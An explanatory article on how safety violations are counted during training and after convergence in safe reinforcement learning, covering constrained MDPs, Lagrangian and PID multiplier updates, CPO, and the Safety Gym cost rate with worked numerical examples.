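# Measuring Safety Violations During Training and After Convergence in Safe Reinforcement Learning

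## What counts as a violation, and when it is measured

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error. At each step the agent receives some information about its surroundings, picks an action, and gets back a number, the reward, that scores the resulting situation. Safe reinforcement learning deals with tasks where some errors do damage. Researchers want the agent to behave safely after training and to do little damage during it. An algorithm can achieve the first without the second, so a published safety figure is hard to interpret without knowing which events it counts and at what stage of training they happened.

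In a simple example from *OptLayer* (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2017), a simulated arm with two joints moves in a plane and has to bring its tip to a target without hitting a round obstacle. Each attempt, called an episode, starts with the arm in a fixed pose and the target and obstacle in random places. It lasts 200 steps of 0.01 seconds each, or fewer if the arm collides. At every step the agent reads the state of the joints and the positions of the target and obstacle, then chooses how far to turn each joint. The policy is the rule that turns these readings into movements, here a small neural network. The reward rises as the tip nears the target, with a bonus inside 3 centimetres and a penalty for a collision. The total reward over an episode is the return.

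*Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2021) describes training as alternating between exploration and updating. During exploration, the agent runs its current policy, usually with some randomness in its choices, and collects experience. During updating, the algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to a high return become more likely. The changed policy then collects the next batch of experience. A training run therefore produces many policies before the final one, and each of them controls the arm for a while.

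### Why the agent has to hit things

Collisions that are harmless in a simulator can do real damage in a factory. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an industrial arm learning to assemble a new product, where a bad movement could break the arm, damage the plant or hurt someone working nearby. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes the problem for model-free agents, which learn directly from outcomes without building a model of their surroundings to plan with. Without prior knowledge, such an agent will avoid a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action, or a similar one, and suffered the result.

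A single violation is usually not enough for an agent to learn to avoid a bad outcome. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) point out in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* that the agent must violate the constraints often enough for the outcome to propagate back through its estimates. The agent judges a situation partly by its estimates of the situations that follow, so it takes repeated updates for the penalty for a crash to affect its estimates of the movements that led to it.

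Pham and colleagues trained their robot arm for 15,000 episodes with each of four collision penalties and counted collisions throughout. With a penalty of 20 points, the arm never learned to avoid the obstacle, because its best strategy was to rush for the bonus and a crash only started a new episode. With 1,000 points, it crashed less but learned to stay near its starting pose and ignore the targets. It earned similar rewards with penalties of 100 and 200 points, but had half as many collisions with 200. Even with a well-chosen penalty, the arm crashed many times while learning to avoid the obstacle.

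A heavy penalty for catastrophes may not eliminate them. Saunders and colleagues penalised agents heavily in three Atari games for outcomes they had defined as catastrophic, such as letting the paddle get close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. The agents learned to cause fewer catastrophes, but the rate did not appear to be approaching zero in any game. In Pong, the researchers traced this to forgetting. After a stretch of good behaviour, the agent lost what it had learned about the danger and had to cause more catastrophes to relearn it.

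Giving the agent some knowledge beforehand can reduce or eliminate violations during training. Saunders and colleagues had a person watch the agent for four and a half hours and block every catastrophic action, then trained a classifier to imitate the blocking. Their agents had no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders, and in Road Runner the rate of deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001. Dalal and colleagues trained a model to predict how the next action would change a measured quantity, such as the distance to a wall. A "safety layer" then replaced each proposed action with the nearest one that the model predicted to be safe. They report zero violations throughout learning.

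That zero excludes any violations that occurred while the model's training data was being collected. The model learned from 1,000 episodes of purely random actions per task, each of which ended at a time limit or at the first violation. Dalal and colleagues treat these episodes as a stand-in for logs that an operator already has, which is reasonable for a data centre with years of temperature records but much less so for a new robot.

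### The constrained problem

Pham's arm received a single number that combined distance and collisions, so someone had to guess how to weigh centimetres against collisions. Ray, Achiam and Amodei object in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the right penalty for a desired level of safety can't be calculated before the algorithm has run. Results can also be very sensitive to the penalty's weight. In a task where a simulated four-legged robot runs in a circle, Achiam and colleagues found that a weight of 1 produced policies with very high costs, while a weight of 5 produced policies that never learned to earn any reward.

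The alternative is to keep a second signal, the cost, separate from the reward. The cost is usually 1 for a step on which something unsafe happens and 0 otherwise. Episodic cost is the sum over one episode, so a robot that spends 40 steps of an episode inside a forbidden area has an episodic cost of 40. The designer then picks a cost limit, d.

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, puts these together. An ordinary Markov decision process lists the states that the environment can be in, the actions open to the agent, the probabilities of moving from one state to another and the rewards. The constrained version adds the cost and the limit. Write R(π) for the expected return of a policy π, and C(π) for its expected episodic cost. The problem is then:

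maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d

"Expected" means the average over all the episodes the policy might produce, given the randomness in its starting conditions, surroundings and actions. Definitions vary slightly. Ray and colleagues add up the costs without discounting, whereas Achiam and colleagues discount them, so that later steps count less. A limit of 25 is therefore a different constraint under each definition.

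The limit d need not be zero. With episodes of 1,000 steps and d = 25, a policy can act unsafely in 2.5% of steps and still count as a solution. The definition separates acceptable policies from unacceptable ones, but a training run produces a series of policies, and the definition does not specify which of them must be acceptable. Ray and colleagues also note that the CMDP framework does not by itself provide a way to evaluate exploration.

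The most common way to solve the problem is the Lagrangian method, which folds the constraint back into a single score:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ × (C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that the algorithm tunes for itself. The agent changes its policy to push L up. Meanwhile the algorithm raises λ when cost is above the limit and lowers it when cost is below, by the rule

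new λ = max(0, λ + α × (C(π) − d))

where α is a small step size. Suppose that λ is 0.5, α is 0.01 and the limit is 25. A policy with an episodic cost of 40 moves λ up to 0.65, and a policy with a cost of 15 moves it down to 0.40. Nobody has to guess the exchange rate any more. But the promise attached to the method concerns its end point. Achiam and colleagues note that only the policy at convergence comes with a guarantee, and Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, consider the method a poor fit wherever safety during training is crucial.

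### Which episodes go into the figure

There are three places to look for violations.

The most direct way to measure violations is to count them on every step the agent takes while it collects data, including random exploratory moves. A real robot breaks things on these steps.

Many researchers also pause training at intervals and run the current policy in separate test episodes, often with random exploration switched off. These tests show clearly how good the policy has become, but they can miss violations by a policy that becomes dangerous just after one test and recovers before the next. Chow and colleagues evaluated a navigating robot over 100 test episodes, but they also note that in practice partly trained policies control the real robot while it gathers more data, and separate tests leave that experience out.

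Finally, violations can be counted in test episodes of the final policy, after learning has stopped. This count matters to a customer who buys a finished robot and never sees the training.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, tested several algorithms on six tasks and reported both the share of unsafe steps in test episodes at convergence and the cost rate during training. The cost rate is the total cost incurred in training divided by the total number of training steps. The two figures can be far apart. On a task where a cart balances a pole without letting it swing too fast, the Lagrangian method had 0.03% unsafe steps in testing but a cost rate of 9.05%, or roughly 9,000 unsafe steps over the 100,000-step training run.

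The comparison between methods also depends on when violations are measured. Feasible Actor-Critic, a variant that lets the multiplier differ from state to state, had 0.02% unsafe steps in testing on the same task, which is indistinguishable from the other method's 0.03%. In training, 2.07% of its steps were unsafe, and the two methods differed fourfold, which the test results alone would not show.

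An algorithm's violation rate can be higher at convergence than during training. On a task with a speed limit for a four-legged robot, the Lagrangian method averaged 27.17% unsafe steps when tested at convergence and 8.01% over training, although the runs varied widely (the 95% confidence interval for the first figure is ±14 points). Zhang and colleagues say they prioritize a safe policy at the end of training over preventing violations along the way.

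### How strict the standard is

Researchers choose which episodes to look at and, separately, what those episodes have to satisfy. For example, a policy with a cost limit of 25 might run for ten episodes, nine with a cost of 10 each and one with a cost of 160.

The average is exactly 25, so the policy meets the CMDP standard, which limits the average. If the limit has to hold in every episode, the policy fails, because one episode reached more than six times the limit. If no unsafe step is allowed, all ten episodes fail.

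The right constraint depends on the harm. Zhang and colleagues suggest limiting the total over an episode for things like energy consumption, where only the sum matters, and constraining every step to avoid accidents. Dalal and colleagues reject constraints on the average for their own applications, such as cooling systems whose temperature must stay below a threshold at all times. Saunders and colleagues adopt the strictest standard, under which a car that is still learning may drive too slowly but must not hit a pedestrian, even on its first day. Ray and colleagues mention standards in between, such as chance constraints, which cap the probability that an episode's total cost reaches some level, and constraints on the average of the worst few outcomes.

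A claim of safety "throughout training" can still use the lenient standard. Constrained Policy Optimization, the algorithm that Achiam and colleagues introduced, aims to keep every policy in the series within the limit, but only on average and only approximately. Their proof allows a new policy to exceed the limit by up to √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)², where δ caps how far one update may change the policy, γ is the discount factor, and ε measures how much the new policy's actions could alter expected cost in the worst state. With γ at 0.99, a typical value, dividing by (1 − γ)² multiplies everything else by 10,000, which makes the bound nearly useless for planning. The evidence for the algorithm comes mostly from experiments.

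### Comparing methods before Safety Gym

The field had no agreed procedure for deciding which algorithm behaved better in experiments like those until Ray and colleagues released their benchmark, Safety Gym, in 2019. They describe two practices in the earlier papers.

One way to measure violations was to plot expected cost against training time and compare it with the limit. Achiam and colleagues compared their algorithm with a Lagrangian-style method this way, and pointed out a spike in the Lagrangian method's cost on the circle-running task at around iteration 350, when the agent learned to run. Their curves are averages over five or ten runs, which tends to flatten a spike that happens at a different time in each run. In most tasks, the plotted cost also includes the predicted risk of entering an unsafe state, because the algorithm constrained that sum.

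In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) aimed to guarantee safety during both training and deployment, and Ray and colleagues place that paper in the same group. In the 2019 follow-up, Chow and colleagues wrote that the Lagrangian method tends to "jiggle around" the limit while their own methods quickly settle below it. That may well be a fair description of the curves, but readers can't work out from it how many unsafe steps either method took.

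The other approach was to count how many times an agent entered an undesired state during training, as Ray and colleagues say Saunders, Pham and Dalal and their respective colleagues did. With these totals, researchers can report that an Atari agent without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each of the three games, or that one collision penalty led to half as many crashes as another. Ray and colleagues also favor counting, and say the measure should cover all of the agent's actual experience, not only separate test runs.

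Counting violations seems clearly better than judging curves by eye, but a total alone is incomplete. Pham's episodes stopped at the first collision, so each could add at most one to the total, which therefore doesn't show how long an agent would have stayed in an unsafe state. The total also doesn't account for the length of the run, so 500 collisions in 15,000 episodes and 500 in 150,000 give the same number.

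## Safety Gym and the cost rate, 2019

The cost rate accounts for length. Ray and colleagues proposed it in November 2019 as a measure for Safety Gym, a fixed set of tasks on which research groups can compare their algorithms. OpenAI's announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), describes the goal as algorithms that are safe even while learning, and uses the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any.

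### Robots, tasks and clutter

Safety Gym runs in the MuJoCo physics simulator, and every environment puts one robot into an arena. The simplest robot, Point, moves on a plane with one control for turning and one for going forwards or backwards. Car has two wheels with separate motors and a third wheel that rolls freely, so it has to coordinate both motors even to drive straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, and it has to learn to walk before it can do anything useful. Its designers shaped it so that random movements should keep it upright and carry it some distance.

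Safety Gym has three tasks. In Goal, the robot has to reach a green circle, and a new circle appears elsewhere as soon as the robot gets there. In Button, several buttons stand around the arena, and the robot has to touch the highlighted one. In Push, it has to move a yellow box into the goal circle. The robot earns a reward for finishing and smaller rewards for progress, such as getting closer to the circle.

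The arena also contains up to five kinds of things to avoid. Hazards are circles on the ground that the robot can drive through, but it incurs a cost for every step it spends inside. Vases are small loose blocks that it must not touch or move. Pillars are rigid and fixed in place. Gremlins move around, so the robot has to keep out of their way. The fifth kind is the wrong buttons in the Button task.

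Three robots and three tasks make nine combinations, and each comes in three levels. Level 0 has nothing unsafe, which lets researchers check whether an algorithm can learn the task. Level 1 has some unsafe objects and level 2 has many more, so these two levels provide 18 constrained environments. In PointGoal1, for example, the Point robot looks for goals among hazards, and hitting the one vase has no cost. PointGoal2 has more hazards, and hitting a vase does have a cost.

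In the experiments, an unsafe step gets a cost of 1 no matter how many unsafe things happen in it, so episodic cost doesn't measure damage. A robot that nudges a vase and a robot that hits a gremlin while standing in a hazard both get a cost of 1 for that step.

Safety Gym randomises the arena's layout at the start of every episode to prevent agents from memorising one safe route, which Ray and colleagues suspected was possible in older benchmarks such as the Atari games. Some layouts are harder to cross than others, so a policy's cost depends partly on luck, and a single episode is weak evidence of how safe the policy is. Safety Gym does not reserve separate layouts for testing, although its tools make that easy to set up.

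Safety Gym also does not set a cost limit. Ray and colleagues consider the limit the designer's decision, and they used d = 25 for every environment in their own experiments.

### What the cost rate measures

Ray and colleagues recommend three numbers for each training run: the final policy's average return, its average episodic cost, and the cost rate, ρ. They describe the cost rate as a measure of regret, which in learning theory is what a learner loses by not knowing the best policy from the start.

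Every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so an average training episode meets the limit of 25 if the cost rate ρ is at most 0.025. At a rate of 0.025, a run of 10 million steps contains 250,000 unsafe steps, and a Doggo run, which lasts 100 million steps, contains 2.5 million. By the benchmark's standard, such a run approximately satisfies the constraint throughout training, although most people who heard that a robot had learned safely would probably expect fewer unsafe steps.

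Ray and colleagues call their choice of the cost rate "nonobvious and potentially controversial" and defend it against two alternatives. They prefer it to total cost because they find it more intuitive and because it allows a fair comparison between runs of somewhat different lengths. They also argue against counting only the cost above the limit. Equal sums of cost usually mean equal amounts of risk, they say, so a good measure should include all costs.

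Suppose one agent has an episodic cost of 24 in each of its 10,000 training episodes and another has an episodic cost of 2. Neither exceeds the limit, so both have zero excess cost, but the first took 240,000 unsafe steps and the second took 20,000. If each unsafe step breaks a vase, it would be odd to call the two runs equally safe. The cost rate distinguishes them, at 0.024 for the first agent and 0.002 for the second.

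On the other hand, a designer who sets the limit at 25 has already accepted an episodic cost of 24. The cost rate still rewards an agent for staying further below the limit, and that extra caution may lower its return. The better measure seems to depend on why the limit was set. Every unsafe step matters if the designer wanted zero cost and allowed more only because the algorithm can't reach zero, but only the cost above the limit matters if nothing bad happens below it, as with the capacity of a battery. *CRAX* (2026), a more recent benchmark, counts only the cost above the limit.

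Ray and colleagues count cost differently for the final policy and for training. They score the final policy by how far its cost exceeds the limit of 25, so a policy with a cost of 24 gets zero, the best possible score. They score training by all the cost incurred, so every unsafe step the same policy took during training would count toward the cost rate.

### Two faults that its authors concede

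Ray and colleagues admit that a very long run can "average away" harm from early in training. For example, an agent might spend its first million steps at a rate of 0.10, four times the target, and then settle at 0.01. After two million steps it would have taken 110,000 unsafe steps, and its cost rate would be 0.055, more than double the target. After ten million steps, with no further change in its behavior, it would have taken 190,000 unsafe steps, and its cost rate would be 0.019, below the target.

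This also means researchers can lower a cost rate by training for longer after the agent has become safe, so comparing cost rates between papers with different training lengths can be misleading. The Safety Gym experiments avoid this problem by comparing runs of equal length for each robot.

Ray and colleagues also concede that a run with large swings in cost can have the same cost rate as a steady one. An agent with an episodic cost of 25 in every episode has a cost rate of 0.025. So does an agent that alternates between 0 and 50, although half of its episodes reach twice the limit. They say the unstable run is clearly less desirable, but they still think the cost rate is a good measure on balance.

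Swings like these occur in practice. In the *Case Study* in the documentation of OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, the costs of two of the algorithms that Ray and colleagues tested fluctuate a lot during training, particularly those of the Lagrangian version of PPO. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports the average cost, the share of training episodes that exceed the limit, and the average excess in those episodes. On the last two measures, the steady agent scores 0% and the alternating agent scores 50%, with an average excess of 25.

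The rules for ranking agents further limit the influence of the cost rate. Any agent that meets the cost limit ranks above every agent that doesn't. The cost rate matters only between agents that both meet the limit, where one agent beats another if it is better on return or cost rate and no worse on the other measure. If researchers apply the limit to the final policy, an agent that exceeded it for most of training and recovered at the end could outrank an agent whose cost stayed at 20 until its final policy reached 27. In practice Ray and colleagues allow some slack for noise, but a high cost rate still can't disqualify an agent.

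### The 2019 results

The experiments compare five algorithms. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), two standard methods designed to keep each update from changing the policy too much, ignore cost. TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian combine these two with the Lagrangian method. The fifth is Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues had introduced two years earlier.

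Point and Car trained for 10 million steps, with an update after every 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes, so each run went through about 333 policies. Doggo trained for 100 million steps with an update after every 60,000, or about 1,667 policies per run. Ray and colleagues ran everything with three random seeds. They tuned the settings by hand and warn that better tuning might improve any of the algorithms.

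To average over environments, they divided each score by the score of unconstrained PPO in the same environment. The violation column uses the final policy's excess over the limit. If PPO ends with an episodic cost of 85, for instance, its excess is 60, and an algorithm that ends at 40 has an excess of 15 and scores 0.25. These are the averages over all 18 environments:

| Algorithm | Return of final policy | Violation by final policy | Cost rate over training |
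|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

With the Lagrangian methods, the final policy's violation was about 2% or 3% of PPO's, but the cost over the whole of training was about a quarter of PPO's. The limit permits some of that cost, so the cost rate could have dropped to 2% of PPO's only if the agents had been far more cautious than required. Still, a reader who saw only the violation column would overestimate how much danger the Lagrangian methods removed.

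TRPO-Lagrangian got only a third of PPO's return, and PPO-Lagrangian got a quarter. Neither beat the other under the ranking rules, because TRPO-Lagrangian had the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian had the lower cost rate.

The averages hide large differences between robots. With Point, TRPO-Lagrangian reached 0.565 of PPO's return, which Ray and colleagues take as evidence that constrained methods can make progress when the robot doesn't have to walk. With Doggo, TRPO-Lagrangian reached 0.054 of PPO's return and PPO-Lagrangian reached 0.0. Their cost rates with Doggo (0.277 and 0.218) were similar to those with Point (0.274 and 0.278), but they are less impressive because the Doggo agents had hardly learned the task and presumably ran into little because they barely got anywhere.

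### The Lagrangian methods against the 0.025 line

Ray and colleagues plot the cost rate in each environment with a dashed line at the limit, 0.025. Their tables give cost rates only for groups of environments, as fractions of PPO's. These fractions are convenient for comparing methods, but they don't show whether a method met the limit.

The plots and tables together allow a rough comparison. The highest mark on each plot's scale is approximately the highest cost rate any method reached. In most cases that method was probably PPO or TRPO, whose average cost rates were nearly identical. Dividing 0.025 by that mark therefore gives the approximate cost rate of a method on the 0.025 line as a fraction of PPO's.

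| Environments | Highest mark on the cost-rate scale | Fraction of it that equals 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| CarPush1, DoggoPush1 | 0.06 | 42% |
| PointPush1 | 0.07 | 36% |
| PointGoal1, PointPush2, CarGoal1 | 0.08 | 31% |
| DoggoGoal1, DoggoPush2 | 0.10 | 25% |
| PointButton1, PointButton2, CarPush2 | 0.15 | 17% |
| PointGoal2, CarGoal2, DoggoGoal2 | 0.20 | 13% |
| CarButton1, CarButton2, DoggoButton1, DoggoButton2 | 0.30 | 8% |

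The same limit is much harder to meet in some environments than in others. In CarPush1, a method has to cut the cost of unconstrained learning by a bit more than half. In the Button environments for Car and Doggo, the cut has to be more than 90%, counting the cost from the beginning of training, before the agent has learned to avoid gremlins and wrong buttons.

A method exactly on the line in all 18 environments would average about 21% of PPO's cost rate. PPO-Lagrangian averaged 24.5% and TRPO-Lagrangian 26.5%, so both were above the line. They were also above it for each robot. For Point, where the line is at about 24%, PPO-Lagrangian had 27.8% and TRPO-Lagrangian 27.4%. The line is at about 20% for both Car and Doggo. PPO-Lagrangian had 23.8% for Car and 21.8% for Doggo, and TRPO-Lagrangian had 24.4% and 27.7%.

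The Lagrangian runs therefore seem to have had cost rates close to 0.025 and, on average, slightly above it. This estimate is crude, because PPO's true rate could be somewhat higher or lower than the top mark, and an error of that size could account for the excess. Still, the estimate fits the other results. The final policies were very close to the limit, so a run with a cost rate above 0.025 must have exceeded the limit earlier in training. Achiam later attributed overshoots of this kind to oscillation of the multiplier.

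### Why CPO did worse than in its own paper

The Safety Gym results reversed those of the earlier CPO paper, in which CPO kept cost close to the limit while a Lagrangian-style method overshot it. In Safety Gym, the Lagrangian methods succeeded, while CPO failed to meet the limit in nearly every environment. OpenAI described the Lagrangian methods as "surprisingly better". Achiam was an author of both papers, so careless reimplementation of CPO by another group does not explain the reversal.

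CPO is supposed to work by predicting the cost of an update before making it. After each batch of experience, the algorithm estimates how small changes to the policy network's weights would affect the return and the cost. Write x for the change in the weights, g for the estimated effect on return, b for the estimated effect on cost, and c for the current cost minus the limit. Achiam sets out the problem that CPO then solves, which in simplified form is:

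maximise g·x, subject to c + b·x ≤ 0 and xᵀHx ≤ δ

The matrix H measures how much a change in the weights alters the agent's behaviour, and δ limits how much the behaviour can change. This limit defines the "trust region" that gives TRPO its name. CPO is in effect TRPO with an extra condition on cost.

Suppose the limit is 25 and the current policy has a cost of 22. Then c is −3, and CPO can take any step predicted to add at most 3 to the cost. If the current cost is 40, then c is 15 and the step has to cut the predicted cost by at least 15. When no step inside the trust region can do that, CPO takes a recovery step that reduces cost without regard to reward. Finally, it shrinks the proposed step if necessary until the estimates from the batch satisfy the conditions.

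CPO relies on cost predictions based on situations that the current policy encountered, but the updated policy will end up in somewhat different ones. Achiam reports that in Safety Gym, CPO kept the predicted cost within the limit while the actual cost exceeded it. He and his co-authors conclude that this approximation caused the violations, and that these environments are harder than the ones on which they had tested CPO before.

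The setups also differed in ways that could have made the predictions worse. In one of the original tasks, a simulated robot collected apples and avoided bombs in episodes of 15 steps, and each CPO update used 50,000 steps, or more than 3,000 episodes. In Safety Gym, an update for Point or Car used 30 episodes, each with its own random layout. But the Lagrangian agents learned from equally small batches, so this can't be the whole explanation.

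Ray and colleagues also left out the safety margin used in the original version of CPO, which added a predicted risk to the cost. When Achiam tested CPO with and without this margin on two of the original tasks, the margin made up for almost all of the approximation error. But CPO nearly met the limit without it, so the errors on those tasks were already small. The missing margin probably mattered more in Safety Gym, where the errors were larger, but the 2019 experiments didn't test CPO with the margin.

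Another possible reason is that CPO calculates its cost penalty from scratch at every update, so if it consistently underestimates cost, it can repeat the error each time. A Lagrange multiplier carries over between updates, so it can keep rising until it offsets a persistent error. Ray and colleagues did not test this explanation.

*GUARD* (2023), another benchmark that reports the cost rate, partly supports the Safety Gym finding about CPO. In its goal tasks with hazards called ghosts, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian had the same cost rate for a point robot, 0.0034, less than half of plain TRPO's 0.0073. CPO again had more unsafe steps than TRPO-Lagrangian for a walking robot (a cost rate of 0.0097 against 0.0054) and a robot arm (0.0159 against 0.0058). It also earned far more reward with both of those robots (about 115 against 15 for the arm).

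### Learning about danger without meeting it

All five algorithms learn without a replay buffer, a store of past experience that an algorithm can learn from repeatedly. Ray and colleagues argue that standard model-free methods without one can't reduce violations during training very far, because they have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. Better tuning would not remove this limitation.

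In their usual forms, PPO, TRPO and CPO learn from the latest batch of experience and then discard it. If a Lagrangian agent becomes so careful that it touches no hazards in 30 episodes, the next batch contains only zeros for cost and no information about which movements lead to hazards. The network still has whatever it learned earlier, but the new data doesn't reinforce it, and the reward continues to favour shorter routes. Eventually one of those routes will probably go through a hazard, and the agent will get new data about hazards by hitting one. The Atari agents that forgot about danger in Pong had a similar problem.

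A cost limit of 25 makes this less visible. Because the agent doesn't have to reach zero cost, the best policy within the limit will often cross the edge of a hazard if doing so saves time. Unsafe steps therefore continue to provide information about hazards throughout training. With a limit of zero, the agent would have to keep avoiding hazards without new data from unsafe steps.

For this reason, Ray and colleagues considered methods with a memory or a model of the environment particularly promising. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) takes the second approach with an algorithm called LAMBDA. It learns a model of the environment, including the cost, from real experience. It then improves the policy on episodes generated by the model, in which the agent can drive into hazards as often as it needs to.

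The model will be wrong in places, so LAMBDA samples several plausible versions of it. It estimates a policy's return with the version that predicts the highest return, which encourages exploration. It estimates the policy's cost with the version that predicts the highest cost. As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on six Safety Gym environments that Ray and colleagues had recommended for researchers with limited computing power. The agent saw only small first-person images. As and colleagues report that it met the constraints in all six environments and needed less experience than the alternatives.

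LAMBDA reduces the number of real violations during learning but doesn't eliminate them, because it still needs real experience to learn what a hazard is.

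## Why Lagrangian methods exceed the limit while learning, 2020

The Lagrangian agents in Safety Gym finished close to the cost limit, but they probably exceeded it earlier in training. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) used control theory to trace this kind of overshoot to the rule that updates the Lagrange multiplier. Their fix adds two terms to one line of the algorithm.

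They also set a stricter goal than the usual CMDP. Write πₖ for the policy after k updates. Their problem is:

maximise R(πₖ), subject to C(πₘ) ≤ d for every m from 0 to k

Ideally, every policy during training should meet the limit, including the untrained one at m = 0. In practice, designers often accept some violations in exchange for reward.

### The penalty adds up past violations

The usual rule adds α × (cost − limit) to the multiplier at every update, so unless the multiplier hits zero, it equals its starting value plus α times the sum of all past differences. Engineers call this integral control. If the multiplier starts at zero, it can't grow until a policy exceeds the limit. It also keeps growing while cost is above the limit, even if the penalty is already large enough and the agent is still adapting to it.

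A toy example shows the delay. Suppose an agent's episodic cost is 100 without any penalty, the limit is 25, and the multiplier starts at 0. Each update adds 0.02 × (cost − 25) to the multiplier. It also moves the cost a fifth of the way towards max(0, 100 − 10 × multiplier), because a policy can only change so much at once. Both calculations use the cost and multiplier from before the update.

| Update | Multiplier | Cost |
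|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 97.0 |
| 3 | 4.44 | 91.6 |
| 4 | 5.77 | 84.4 |
| 5 | 6.96 | 76.0 |
| 6 | 7.98 | 66.9 |
| 7 | 8.82 | 57.5 |
| 8 | 9.47 | 48.4 |
| 9 | 9.94 | 39.8 |
| 10 | 10.23 | 32.0 |
| 11 | 10.37 | 25.6 |
| 12 | 10.38 | 20.4 |
| 18 | 8.91 | 7.7 |
| 23 | 7.41 | 15.2 |
| 29 | 6.84 | 26.2 |
| 34 | 7.12 | 29.1 |
| 45 | 7.66 | 24.9 |

A multiplier of 7.5 is enough to bring cost down to 25, because 100 − 10 × 7.5 = 25. The multiplier passes 7.5 at the sixth update, when cost is still 66.9, and keeps rising until the twelfth, when cost first falls below 25.

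By then the penalty is too heavy. Cost drops to 7.7, so the agent is far more cautious than the designer asked and presumably gives up reward. The multiplier shrinks slowly, falls below 7.5, and at update 29 cost exceeds the limit again. This second violation is much milder, peaking at 29.1, but lasts 16 updates.

The multiplier lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle, so it is highest when cost crosses the limit on its way down and lowest when cost crosses on its way up. Stooke and colleagues found the same lag in Safety Gym's DoggoButton1, where cost and multiplier oscillated throughout training with a cost limit of 200. In most Safety Gym environments, they saw either similar oscillations or an overshoot that was slow to settle.

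The pattern is older than deep reinforcement learning. John Platt and Alan Barr analysed the same kind of update for neural networks in 1988. If x stands for the parameters, f for the quantity to minimise and g for the amount by which the constraint is broken, they showed that x obeys:

x″ + A x′ + α g(x) ∇g(x) = 0

This is the equation of an oscillator, such as a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the system back towards the constraint, and A, which depends on the curvature of f and g, acts like friction. With enough friction the system settles, but it can swing back and forth first.

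Stooke and colleagues note that convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods rely on updating the multiplier more slowly than the policy, which implies that many policies may violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect. The slow updates these proofs rely on can therefore increase violations during training.

### What the proportional and derivative terms add

The most common controller in industry, PID, combines three signals: the current error (proportional), the accumulated error (integral) and the rate of change (derivative). The usual multiplier update has only the integral part. The new rule is:

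λ = max(0, K_P × Δ + K_I × I + K_D × ∂)

Here Δ is the current cost minus the limit, and I is the running sum of Δ, which the algorithm keeps from going below zero. ∂ is the rise in cost since an earlier policy, or zero if cost fell. The gains K_P, K_I and K_D set how strongly Δ, I and ∂ affect the penalty. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the old method.

The proportional term responds to the latest measurement and is zero when cost is at the limit. Adding it to the toy run with K_P = 0.1 raises the multiplier to 9.0 at the first update, compared with 1.5 under the old rule. Cost then falls to 52.8 by the fourth update (84.4 under the old rule) and 38.8 by the sixth (66.9). Because the proportional term shrinks as cost falls, the multiplier doesn't overshoot as it did before. Cost approaches 25 from above and stays there.

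In Platt and Barr's equation, the extra term increases the damping from A to A + β∇g∇gᵀ, where β is the strength of the proportional term. The added matrix is positive semidefinite, so it never reduces damping.

Only the derivative term can raise the penalty before a violation. It has no effect at the start of the toy run because cost there only falls. But many agents start out clumsy and cause little damage until they learn to move quickly, when cost climbs. Suppose cost rises from 10 to 20 in one update, K_D and K_P are both 0.1, and the accumulated sum is zero. The derivative part contributes 1.0 and the proportional part −0.5, so the agent gets a penalty of 0.5 while its cost is still 5 below the limit. Stooke and colleagues warn that the derivative term may be prone to instability.

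### Results in Safety Gym

The experiments combine the new rule with PPO. Each iteration collects 128 steps from each of 104 parallel environments, or about 13,300 steps, and changes the multiplier once. Because raw costs are noisy, the controller smooths the proportional signal with a moving average that puts a weight of 0.95 on its old value. This delays the signal by roughly 20 updates, or more than 250,000 environment steps, so the method is fast only compared with the integral rule.

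In DoggoButton1, Stooke and colleagues compared the two rules at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200, with K_I at 0.01. Costs and returns oscillated without the proportional term, and setting K_P to 1 damped the oscillations. These limits are generous. The Safety Gym experiments used 25, and a limit of 200 lets the robot act unsafely in a fifth of an episode's 1,000 steps.

To score a whole run, they add up the excess cost of every policy in it:

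C_FOM = Σₖ max(0, D(πₖ) − d)

D(πₖ) is the undiscounted episodic cost of the policy after k updates. The algorithm estimates it from the learning data, without separate test runs. "FOM" stands for figure of merit, and lower is better. In the toy run with the old rule, the first twelve policies have a total excess of 519, and the second violation adds 41.

Unlike Safety Gym's cost rate, this figure ignores cost below the limit, so training safe policies for longer at the end of a run doesn't lower it. This removes one fault acknowledged in the Safety Gym paper. However, the figure uses the average cost for each policy, so a batch with one terrible episode and a dozen clean ones may count as no violation. The sum also depends on the number of updates in a run, which makes it hard to compare between papers.

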